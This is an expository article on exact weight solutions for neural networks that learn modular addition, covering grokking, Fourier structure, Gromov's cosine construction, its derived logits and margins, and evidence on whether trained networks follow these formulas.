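# What exact weight solutions add to the interpretation of neural networks

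## Two ways to explain a network that adds

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. People design the procedure that trains the network, but they don't set these numbers, called weights, by hand. For most networks, researchers can only work backwards from the trained weights to a hypothesis about what they do. For a few small tasks, however, a formula gives every weight of a network that solves the task, and researchers can derive the network's behaviour from the formula with pencil and paper. Such a formula is called an exact weight solution. The best-studied case is modular addition.

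### The task and the network

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. For example, when p = 23, the sum of 17 and 9 is 26, which leaves a remainder of 3. Clocks work the same way with p = 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The task has p² possible inputs, or 529 when p = 23, so a computer can find a network's accuracy by brute force, running it on every input.

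Each of the two numbers enters the network as a one-hot input, a list of p numbers with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. When p is 23, for example, 17 becomes a list of 23 entries with a 1 in the position for 17. This encoding doesn't indicate that 17 comes after 16, or that 9 is smaller than both. A network can learn the order of the numbers only from the addition table.

The simplest network that researchers use for this task has two layers of weights with a row of hidden neurons between them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used 512 hidden neurons for p = 23. Each neuron m has a list of 23 input weights, uₘ, and a list of 23 output weights, wₘ. For inputs a and b, the neuron takes the entries of its input list at positions a and b, adds them, and passes the sum through an activation function σ. The usual choice is ReLU,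 which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Theorists often prefer squaring, because it makes the algebra easier. The neuron then multiplies the result by each entry of its output list, which raises or lowers the score of every possible answer. In symbols, the score of a candidate answer c is

logit(c) = Σₘ wₘ[c] · σ(uₘ[a] + uₘ[b]).

These scores are called logits, and the network's prediction is the answer with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. All of the network's 23,552 weights affect the output through that one line. Some versions of the network have a separate list of input weights for each of the two numbers, which makes them larger but hardly changes the mathematics.

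### Weights as waves

Before training, a neuron's 23 input weights are random and a plot of them looks like noise. Any such list, however irregular, is nevertheless exactly a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, the number of times it repeats over the p inputs, and a phase φ, how far it is shifted along them. It also has a magnitude A, its height. For p = 23,

u[j] = A₀ + A₁ cos(2π·1·j/23 + φ₁) + … + A₁₁ cos(2π·11·j/23 + φ₁₁).

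Eleven frequencies are enough, because on whole numbers any faster wave takes the same values as one of the slower ones. One constant, 11 magnitudes and 11 phases make 23 numbers, as many as in the original list. The rewriting, called the discrete Fourier transform, therefore loses no information.

Waves suit this task because angles add in the same way as remainders. A wave of frequency 1 places the numbers 0 to 22 at equal steps round a circle, with 17 at 17/23 of a turn and 9 at 9/23. Together they make 26/23, which is the same point as 3/23 because a whole turn returns to the same place, and 3 is the remainder when 26 is divided by 23. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a more general lemma that moving from x to x + c changes only a wave's phase. It also cautions that a network "need not implement this formula literally". Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves,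 so writing one that way is evidence about the network only when nearly all of the magnitude sits in one frequency or very few.

### How addition became a test case

Researchers took up modular arithmetic because networks can fit the training examples long before they generalise to new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on part of an operation table and tested them on the rest. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach the same level. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

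Power and colleagues chose the settings for that run to show how late generalisation can begin, and they left out weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. In other experiments, the network needed less than half as much training data with weight decay as with most of the other changes they tried. They also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. The network had received each number as an arbitrary symbol, but in the plot the numbers lay along a closed loop on which each step added 8.

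In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what such a network computes. Their transformer had one layer with 512 hidden neurons, and it learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. When the researchers rewrote its first matrix of weights as waves, only 6 of the 56 frequencies had appreciable size. The later parts of the network made substantial use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

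The inferred algorithm works on angles. The first weights turn a and b into sines and cosines at the five frequencies, which places each number on five circles. The middle of the network combines these using trigonometric identities, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. For each candidate c, the last weights subtract c's angle from that sum. This gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each frequency k, and the network adds the five results.

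If c is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. At any single frequency, some wrong answers give cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, which is almost as high. But these wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the cosines widens the gap between the right answer and the rest.

Two kinds of evidence, fits and ablations, support this account. Fits measure how much of the network's activity the proposed terms reproduce. Cosines of the form above, at the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a short expression in one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the neuron's variation. Ablations replace part of a network's activity with zero, an average or another input's values to test what that part does. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss (the measure of error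 that training tries to reduce) rose significantly. When they kept the five and removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used a similar ablation on networks that add modulo 31 and also found that they rely on a small set of frequencies.

That 70% fall is good evidence that the network adds using the five frequencies. It also means that the network was computing something else, which was slightly harmful and which the algorithm doesn't describe. The neurons, too, are only partly explained. Replacing the 433 well-fitted neurons with their fitted expressions had no effect on accuracy, but the other 79 ran as before. In a stricter test, Nanda and colleagues reduced every neuron to its terms in a + b, and the loss fell by 77%. So the network can add without the rest of what its neurons compute, though nobody had explained what that was.

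Knowing the five frequencies, they could also trace the wave-based computation through training. It grew from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while error on unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement known as grokking came afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

Modular addition has since become a standard task in interpretability research. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites work that found similar wave patterns in large language models doing arithmetic, which partly explains the interest in such a small task.

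### From network to hypothesis, from formula to behaviour

The work of Nanda and colleagues is the model case of reverse engineering, which means inferring how a trained network computes by measuring its weights and activations and intervening on them. The result is often a circuit, the part of a network said to carry out a given behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a set of components and the connections along which information flows between them. They warn that such explanations are often incomplete. An analysis can find one real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the first pathway would have been enough by itself.

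An exact weight solution starts with a formula for the weights instead of a trained network. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a two-layer network in which every weight is the value of a cosine, and derives its output for an arbitrary pair of inputs. The algebra shows why the correct answer gets the highest output, and it covers all p² input pairs, whereas an ablation gives an average over the inputs that were run. But the derivation applies to an idealised network whose weights follow the formula exactly. Only measurement can show whether any trained network resembles it.

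Exact weight solutions are also limited to tasks for which someone has found a formula. Networks can learn modular multiplication, so researchers can try to reverse engineer them, but Gromov had no formula for the weights.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) draw a related contrast, describing mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and hoping for a mathematical theory that would be its physics. They list modular arithmetic among the small nonlinear problems where such theory has made progress. However, the theory they have in mind is mostly about training, and a formula for finished weights does not explain how training would arrive at them.

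### Three claims in the word "exact"

People who call a weight solution exact may mean that the weight formula solves the task, that the idealised network's outputs also have a known formula, or that trained networks follow the weight formula. These meanings are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that the formula solves the task, and even this usually depends on a condition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) studies ReLU networks with cosine weights, where each neuron's two input phases are random and its output phase is their sum. It proves that the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. Gromov had only numerical evidence for ReLU. The proof covers only the limit, so a network of a given width may still get sums wrong.

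Success at the task also does not show which formula a network uses. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealised networks, one built from cosines, one from square waves (which jump between two values) and one from a mixture of the two. It proves that all three almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the width grows. A trained network that adds without error could be close to any of these or to none of them.

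A closed form for the outputs is a stronger result, because it gives every logit and therefore the margin. He and colleagues obtained one for a network with squaring in place of ReLU. They assumed that every frequency has the same number of neurons, that all neurons are equally strong, that each output phase is twice the input phase, and that the phases within each frequency balance out. For 17 + 9 modulo 23, in suitable units, the correct answer 3 then scores 10.5, the answers 11 and 18 score 4.75 each, and the remaining 20 answers score −1. Modulo 23, 11 is 17 + 17 and 18 is 9 + 9. The formula therefore predicts both the network's answer and the mistakes it comes closest to making.

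Their trained network meets these assumptions only roughly. It used ReLU instead of squaring, and 512 neurons cannot divide evenly among 11 frequencies. He and colleagues defend the change of activation function by showing that accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with squaring in a network they had already trained. This makes the idealised network a plausible stand-in for the trained one, but the two are not the same, and the logits above come from the idealised network.

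A theorem of Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), partly connects the formula to training. It applies to squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 88 for p = 23. Any such network with the largest possible margin must consist of single-frequency cosines with matching phases and must use every frequency at least once. However, training might stop at a network that doesn't have the largest margin.

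Whether trained networks follow the formula therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence varies in strength. *Assign and Add* (2026) plots a neuron from a trained model that matches Gromov's formula almost perfectly at frequency 11, but this is only one neuron. Gromov found that trained weights are close to the formula but fairly noisy. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases that the formula chooses at random.

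Training does not always produce the pattern, either. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proved that, with positive probability over its starting weights, a lone ReLU neuron shuts off permanently while its weights are spread over more than one frequency. One neuron cannot learn the addition table, so we can infer little from this result about networks that can. But it shows that training on this task does not force every neuron into a single frequency.

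Cosine weights solve modular addition, and their outputs have a closed form. Both results are algebraic, so they hold whether or not any trained network uses such weights.

Exact weight solutions might help interpretability research in four ways. First, researchers could test whether an explanation is complete by comparing a trained network with the idealised one and looking for what the formula leaves out. Second, the solutions could lead to compact proofs, which show that a network's accuracy is at least some value and are shorter than a check of every input. Third, they could supply ground truth, meaning correct answers about a network's inner workings that are known independently of the tool being tested. Researchers could use it to test methods that search for circuits, and dictionary methods, which break a network's activations into a sum of learned directions. Fourth, a good enough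 theory of the weights might let researchers predict something about a training run before it starts. Nanda and colleagues could trace grokking after the fact but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

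## How the formula produces the answer

The output of the cosine network that Gromov proposed follows from a few lines of trigonometry. The network uses squaring as its activation function and has a separate list of input weights for each of the two numbers. Neuron k has frequency k and three phases: α for the first number, β for the second and γ for the output. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the three weights that matter are

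- cos A, where A = 2πka/p + α, for the first number
- cos B, where B = 2πkb/p + β, for the second number
- cos C, where C = 2πkc/p + γ, for the output.

The neuron therefore contributes (cos A + cos B)² · cos C to the logit of c, apart from a constant factor that doesn't change which answer scores highest.

### One neuron, nine waves

The network can add because squaring multiplies the two cosines together. A product of two cosines is the same as a sum of two other cosines, one at the sum of the angles and one at the difference:

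cos X · cos Y = ½ cos(X + Y) + ½ cos(X − Y).

Squaring the neuron's input therefore gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) depends on the inputs only through a + b, which is what the task requires. The other terms are by-products. Multiplying by the output weight cos C then splits each cosine into two and turns the constant 1 into cos C, so the neuron contributes nine waves.

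| Wave | Height | Answer c it favours | Phase left if γ = α + β | Phase left if also α = β = φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(A + B − C) | ½ | a + b | 0 | 0 |
| cos(2A − C) | ¼ | 2a | α − β | 0 |
| cos(2B − C) | ¼ | 2b | β − α | 0 |
| cos C | 1 | 0 | α + β | 2φ |
| cos(A − B − C) | ½ | a − b | −2β | −2φ |
| cos(A − B + C) | ½ | b − a | 2α | 2φ |
| cos(A + B + C) | ½ | −(a + b) | 2α + 2β | 4φ |
| cos(2A + C) | ¼ | −2a | 3α + β | 4φ |
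| cos(2B + C) | ¼ | −2b | α + 3β | 4φ |

If no phase were left over, each wave would peak at the same answer for every frequency. The third column gives that answer, modulo p. Only cos(A + B − C) peaks at the right answer. The last column applies to networks, discussed below, that use one list of input weights for both numbers.

### The phase rule and the need for width

Gromov's phase rule, γ = α + β, sets the output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases. The phases in cos(A + B − C) then cancel, leaving cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the same wave that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer's logits. Together, N neurons contribute N/2 at the right answer and, if they cover the full set of frequencies evenly, almost nothing at a wrong answer.

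The other eight waves still contain some combination of the phases α and β. Gromov draws these two phases at random for each neuron, so the unwanted waves are as likely to lower a logit as to raise it, and they partly cancel. In a network with N neurons, their sum is typically about √N, compared with N/2 for the wanted wave. With 16 neurons, the unwanted waves add up to about 4 and the wanted wave to 8. With 128 neurons, the totals are about 11 and 64.

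Widening Gromov's network adds only more neurons with the same frequencies and different phases, which makes the cancellation more complete. Gromov's plot of the logit for the answer 6 modulo 97 shows the terms that don't fully cancel. Besides the strong peak where a + b = 6, the idealised network has weak peaks where 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6, all of which are in the table.

The nine-wave expansion works only for squaring. For ReLU, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* instead averages a neuron's contribution over its random phases. The average is again a cosine that peaks at the right answer, with a height of 4/(3π²), or about 0.135. A single neuron's contribution varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.48. For squaring, the same calculation gives a height of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.03, so its signal-to-noise ratio is higher (0.49,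 compared with 0.28 for ReLU).

Since this ratio grows with the square root of the width, a ReLU network should need roughly three times as many neurons to be equally accurate. The accuracies that *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports for addition modulo 97, averaged over 40 random draws, fit this estimate well:

| Neurons with squaring | Accuracy | Neurons with ReLU | Accuracy |
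|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 96 | 58.5% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 192 | 92.2% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 384 | 99.87% |

### Choosing the phases

Random phases are convenient, but a network can do without them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, chose phases that make the unwanted waves cancel exactly. They first expanded cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) into four products, each with one factor for a, one for b and one for c. Two squaring neurons can compute such a product, because

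(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

Eight neurons per frequency are therefore enough, or 4(p − 1) in all. In suitable units, the right answer scores (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer scores −½. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) gives exact solutions that use only six or four neurons per frequency. The four-neuron solutions need about 2p neurons in all.

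Morwani and colleagues also used the difference of two squares to build a very different network. It has two neurons for every possible pair of inputs, 2p² in all, which raise the logit of the right answer for that pair and have no effect for other inputs. This is also an exact weight solution, but it only stores a table of answers, so it would work equally well if the answers were random. A formula can therefore be exact without explaining anything about addition. The cosine formula is informative because it uses the structure of the task, and so needs far fewer neurons.

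### One list of weights for both numbers

In the network that He and colleagues studied, both input numbers use the same list of input weights. Each neuron therefore has one input phase φ, so α = β = φ, and by the phase rule its output phase is 2φ.

Sharing the list leaves cos(2A − C) and cos(2B − C) with no phase, as the last column of the table of waves shows, so no choice of φ can remove them. These two waves raise the scores of the wrong answers 2a and 2b. The other six waves keep a phase of 2φ, −2φ or 4φ, so a suitable set of neurons can still cancel them.

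The condition for exact cancellation is that, for each frequency,

Σ exp(2iφ) = 0 and Σ exp(4iφ) = 0,

where the sums run over the neurons with that frequency. To picture this, draw an arrow of length 1 for each neuron, pointing in the direction 2φ. The arrows must add up to zero, and they must do so again when they point in the directions 4φ. Two neurons can't satisfy both parts. Their arrows would have to point in opposite directions at 2φ, and would then point in the same direction at 4φ. Three neurons with phases a third of a turn apart satisfy both.

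Suppose that every frequency has N such neurons and that all the cosines have height 1. One frequency then contributes

N · {½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + ¼ cos(2πk(2a − c)/p) + ¼ cos(2πk(2b − c)/p)}.

The last step is to add up the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2. For any whole number z, the sum of cos(2πkz/p) over these frequencies is (p − 1)/2 if z is a multiple of p, and −½ if it isn't. Applying this to each of the three cosines gives the formula of He and colleagues:

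logit(c) = (N/2) · {−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])}.

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true modulo p, and 0 otherwise. The right answer gets a bonus of p/2, and the false peaks at 2a and 2b each get half as much. For unequal inputs, the margin is Np/8. For equal inputs, 2a and 2b both equal the right answer, so it gets all three bonuses and the margin rises to Np/2.

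The algebra also shows why p has to be odd. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 8 is 10, while 2 + 2 and 8 + 8 both give 4. The two false peaks therefore add up at 4 and are together as high as the true peak at 10. The network's output is the same for both answers, however many neurons it has. This problem disappears with separate input lists and independent phases.

Squaring is also why the network needs so many neurons. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) proved that two neurons with sine activations and shared input weights can add modulo any p without error. One neuron can compute the sine of the angle 2π(a + b)/p, and the other can compute its cosine by adding a quarter turn, half of it from each input. The output weights then combine the two into cos(2π(a + b − c)/p), with no by-products to cancel. However, this construction uses a single frequency,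 so its margin is only 1 − cos(2π/p), or about 0.04 for p = 23.

### Nine neurons that add modulo 7

For p = 7, the formula gives a network small enough to check with a calculator. It uses three frequencies (1, 2 and 3), each with three neurons whose phases are 0°, 120° and 240°. All cosines have height 1. Take the inputs 1 and 3, whose sum is 4.

The neuron with frequency 3 and phase 240° has input weights of 0.826 for 1 and 0.956 for 3. Their sum is 1.782, and its square is 3.175. The neuron's output weight for the answer 4 is 0.956, so it raises that logit by 3.034. The other two neurons with frequency 3 lower the same logit by 0.281 and 0.318, so the three together contribute 2.435. The same calculation for every frequency and every answer gives the following logits.

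| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 1.166 | 0.149 | 2.435 | 3.75 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.260 | −0.134 | 1.518 | 1.125 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.727 | −0.033 | −2.194 | −1.5 |
| 0 and 1 | −1.051 | 0.093 | −0.542 | −1.5 |

The false peaks are at 2 and 6, which are 1 + 1 and 3 + 3. The general formula gives the same values without this arithmetic. With N = 3 and p = 7, the right answer scores 1.5 × (−1 + 3.5) = 3.75, the false peaks score 1.5 × (−1 + 1.75) = 1.125, and the rest score −1.5.

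The margin is 3.75 − 1.125 = 2.625 for each of the 42 pairs of unequal inputs and 10.5 for each of the seven pairs of equal inputs. So the network is right on all 49 pairs, and we know how close it comes to a mistake on each.

The margin also determines how confident the network is. Networks usually convert logits to probabilities with a function called softmax, which here gives the answer 4 a probability of about 86%. Doubling every weight would multiply all the logits by eight, because the formula squares the input weights but not the output weights. The margin would become 21, and the combined probability of the wrong answers would be less than two in a billion. He and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that their idealised network can come as close to certainty as one likes if its weights are large enough.

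### What the derivation adds to measurement

The derivation gives the margins and the false peaks for every odd p and every number of neurons that meets the conditions. On a task this small, brute force would also find them, but only for one network at a time. The derivation also shows that the false peaks come from squaring combined with a shared input list, so separate lists with suitable phases should remove them.

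The derivation can also correct a misleading ablation. In the example above, frequency 2 contributes only 0.149 of the right answer's 3.75, so removing it would barely affect the result for inputs 1 and 3. It would be easy to conclude that the network hardly uses this frequency. But the three surviving waves of one frequency combine into

N · cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which means that a frequency's influence depends on the difference between the inputs. For inputs 1 and 4, frequency 2 contributes 2.435 of the 3.75, more than the other two together. Averaging an ablation over all inputs would reveal that every frequency matters, but not that they take turns according to a − b.

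A third example comes from tests by He and colleagues on idealised networks with 128 neurons. With a single frequency the average loss was 1.64, with four it was 0.029, and with the full set it was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. More frequencies were better, as one would expect. They then kept all the frequencies but spread the phases over only part of the circle, and here the results look odd:

| Range of phases | Loss | Average of exp(2iφ), size |
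|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4π | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| 0 to 0.8π | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.23 |
| 0 to 1.2π | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.16 |
| 0 to 1.6π | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| 0 to 2π | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |

Widening the range from 1.2π to 1.6π made the loss about 300 times larger. The last column, which follows from the cancellation condition for evenly spread phases, suggests that this happened because the phases balance slightly worse over 1.6π than over 1.2π, not because of noise. The condition also implies, though the tests didn't cover this, that phases spread evenly over half the circle, from 0 to π, should work as well as phases spread over all of it.

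### Other modular functions

The derivation uses the inputs only through the angles of their waves, so those angles don't have to be in numerical order. Gromov used this to extend the formula to any function of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) modulo p. The input weight for n becomes cos(2πk·f₁(n)/p + α), the weight for m changes in the same way, and the output weights stay the same. For n² + m², for example, position 3 in the first number's list holds the weight that the original formula gives to 9. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, and the network reaches 100% accuracy.

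A further function F can act on the sum, giving F(f₁(n) + f₂(m)). If F has a different value for every sum, the outputs only need relabelling, so that answer q gets the weights the addition network would have for the sum F⁻¹(q). If several sums share a value, the formula can use only one of them. For example, in (n + m)² modulo 97, every non-zero square has two square roots, r and −r, so the formula is right for 49 of the 97 possible sums (zero and one from each of the 48 pairs), or 50.5%. Gromov reports an accuracy of about 51%. In general, if b sums lead to each answer, the accuracy is about 100%/b.

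This is a limitation of the formula, not of the network. Gromov's plots of a trained network's logits show four lines of high values, a pair for each square root, where the formula gives only two. The algebra also allows four. Since logits are linear in the output weights, adding the output waves for r and −r produces a peak at both roots.

Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but Doshi and colleagues found one in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) by using logarithms. When p is prime, the powers of a suitable number g include every non-zero remainder. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, their product is the ninth. The powers repeat after six, so the ninth equals the third, which is 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 also leaves a remainder of 6. Multiplying modulo p becomes adding exponents modulo p − 1, so the cosine formula applies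 once the inputs and outputs are relabelled by their exponents. Zero isn't a power of g, so it gets its own neuron.

Doshi and colleagues also extended the formula to sums of more than two numbers. For S numbers, the activation function raises its input to the power S instead of squaring it. This produces many more unwanted waves, and the width needed to suppress them grows exponentially with S.

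Both addition and multiplication have the form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)). Doshi and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training reaches perfect test accuracy on modular polynomials of this form. Their experiments show a clear difference between polynomials with and without this form, but they have no proof. Networks seem unable to learn n³ + nm² + m, which lacks the form. Gromov's trained networks never exceeded 1% accuracy on unseen pairs for this polynomial.

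Doshi and colleagues built networks for arbitrary modular polynomials in two variables by connecting smaller networks whose weights are given by formulas. A separate multiplication network computes each term, a softmax makes its output nearly one-hot, and an addition network sums the terms. With enough width, the combined network generalises even on polynomials that standard networks fail to learn.

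## Whether trained networks follow the formula

The networks in the previous section add correctly because someone chose their weights. A trained network gets its weights from an optimiser, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Gromov concluded that the trained weights follow the formula, and claimed "complete interpretability" of what the network learns. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) replied that the evidence didn't support this.

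### Gromov's evidence and the objection to it

The most direct test is whether trained networks follow the phase rule, α + β − γ = 0. Random weights would make every value of α + β − γ equally likely, but Gromov found that the values in trained networks were sharply concentrated around 0. The peak was narrower after training with AdamW than after plain gradient descent. AdamW is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay.

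Trained networks also need fewer neurons than the formula, apparently because training finds phases that cancel the unwanted waves better than random phases do. In Gromov's plots, the idealised network's logit for the answer 6 has weak false peaks that are missing from the trained network's logit.

The input weights in Gromov's trained networks were also further from single waves than the formula's, a difference that is harder to interpret. Gromov scored each neuron by squaring every Fourier component's share of the total and adding up the results, so the score is high if one frequency dominates and low if many contribute. The average score was still below the formula's at the end of training. Gromov attributed the gap to noise, and it narrowed with more training and more data.

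Yip and colleagues object that Gromov showed only that the weights are roughly single-frequency, and that a network with such weights might still use a different algorithm. The evidence is stronger than they suggest, because the phase sums are a more specific test. But both tests use only each neuron's strongest wave, so they can't show whether the rest of the weights matter.

Some claims of completeness rest on less evidence. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a network that reads two numbers in sequence and adds them modulo 113. The same six frequencies dominated at every stage. Sines and cosines of the summed angle fitted the network's final state with errors of 0.3% to 1.7%, and accuracy fell to chance when Rangamani removed all six frequencies. Rangamani calls the result a "complete description" of how the network adds.

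The description covers every stage, but it doesn't derive how the network turns two separate angles into their sum. Six frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, account for 12 components. Most of the weight matrices needed exactly 12 for full accuracy, but the matrix that carries information from one step to the next needed 32. The description doesn't explain the other 20.

### Doubled phases and swapped activation functions

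He and colleagues checked more of the formula's conditions in their ReLU network with p = 23 and 512 neurons. The output phases were twice the input phases φ, as the formula requires when both numbers share one list of weights. All 11 frequencies were present, and the waves had nearly equal heights. Within each frequency, the phases were spread so evenly that the averages of the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all close to 0, although exact cancellation requires this only for 2φ and 4φ.

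These were favourable conditions. The researchers trained the network on all 529 pairs, which gives cleaner weights than holding some back, and they saw the even spread only in wide networks.

They also replaced the activation function after training, without changing any weights:

| Activation function at test time | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as in training | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Absolute value of x | 100% | 0.000 |
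| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| x⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
| eˣ | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x | 4.1% | 4.246 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.891 |

Guessing would give 1 in 23, or 4.3%, so x and x³ destroy the network's ability to add. It seems odd that x² and x⁴ should work perfectly while x³ fails, but the formula gives a reason. A neuron's input is

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + φ) = 2 cos(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ),

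and its output weight for the answer c is cos(2πkc/p + 2φ). Now take another neuron whose phase is half a turn further on. Its input has the opposite sign, because cos(x + π) = −cos x. Its output weights are the same, because doubling half a turn gives a whole turn. If the activation function is odd, like x and x³, the two neurons' contributions cancel. If it is even, like x² and x⁴, they add up.

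ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. When phases are evenly spread, every neuron with input x has a partner with input −x, at least approximately. The x/2 terms then cancel, leaving only the |x|/2 terms. Activation functions that raise x to a higher power increase the loss, probably because they amplify the variation in the factor cos(πk(a − b)/p) across input pairs. At the eighth power, a frequency contributes almost nothing for many pairs of inputs.

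The swap is a severe intervention, because it changes the output of every neuron at once. But the argument uses only the pairing of opposite neurons, so weights with a different wave shape would pass the same test as long as half a turn reversed their sign.

### Matching whole groups of neurons

Tian grouped the trained neurons by frequency and compared each group's weights with exact solutions. The networks had 512 neurons, used squaring and separate input lists, and learned addition modulo 23, 71 and 127. After training, essentially every frequency had four or six active neurons, as in Tian's exact solutions, although there was room for many more.

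Tian then searched through the possible orderings of each group to split it into two smaller factors, typically with an error of 5% or less, and compared these with the factors in the theory. Factors counted as matching if the distance between them was below about 10% of their size, and around 95% of the groups matched. Tian calls the match exact, but only the structure matches exactly, and some weights differ from the theory.

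The number of neuron groups of one special kind is more persuasive evidence than the match rate. A four-neuron group doesn't cancel all the unwanted waves. It leaves the wave cos C, which favours the same answers whatever the inputs are. A special kind of six-neuron group, with small extra waves at the other frequencies in its output weights, can cancel these remainders for the whole network, so one such group should be enough. Trained networks had between 1.2 and 1.4 of them on average for p = 23, 71 and 127. Their share of all groups fell from 11% to 4% and then 2%, while the number of frequencies rose from 11 to 35 and then 63.

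A measure of how closely a neuron's output weights match a single wave would count those extra waves as noise, even though they are necessary.

Tian's networks used the activation function and loss for which the theory is exact, so a high match rate is less surprising than it would be for ReLU networks. The theory also allows solutions that training never produced. Tian attributes this to a bias in the training process but does not derive that bias.

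### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that networks with perfect accuracy can add in different ways. They use the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, which has to multiply the coordinates of a and b on their circle. A transformer can do this easily with attention, the mechanism by which it weights its inputs, because attention multiplies quantities that depend on the inputs.

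The alternative, called the pizza, needs no such multiplication. It takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle instead of on its edge. The line from the centre through the midpoint gives half the summed angle, and doubling that angle gives the sum. Absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, are enough for the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t.

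The two algorithms produce different logits for a frequency k:

- Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
- Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but both pairs give the pizza algorithm the same midpoint at that frequency, so it needs other frequencies to separate them.

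Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight. They measured how little the correct answer's logit depended on a − b, from 0 (the difference determines it) to 1 (the difference is irrelevant). A typical network with ordinary attention scored 0.85, and one with fixed attention scored 0.17. When they restricted the fixed-attention network's inputs to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the clock formula for about 75%.

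Further runs mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the resulting networks changed fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to become clocks, and one network with a width of 1,024 became a pizza even with fully ordinary attention.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged their inputs in clean circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict, so some of the rest may have used waves in a less tidy arrangement. Others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these.

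The cosine formula alone doesn't determine whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. If a squaring network uses the same input weights for both numbers, its logits have the factor cos²(πk(a − b)/p), the square of the pizza's factor. If each number has its own input weights, with independent phases, the dependence on a − b averages out and leaves the clock's logits. This averaging works for any activation function.

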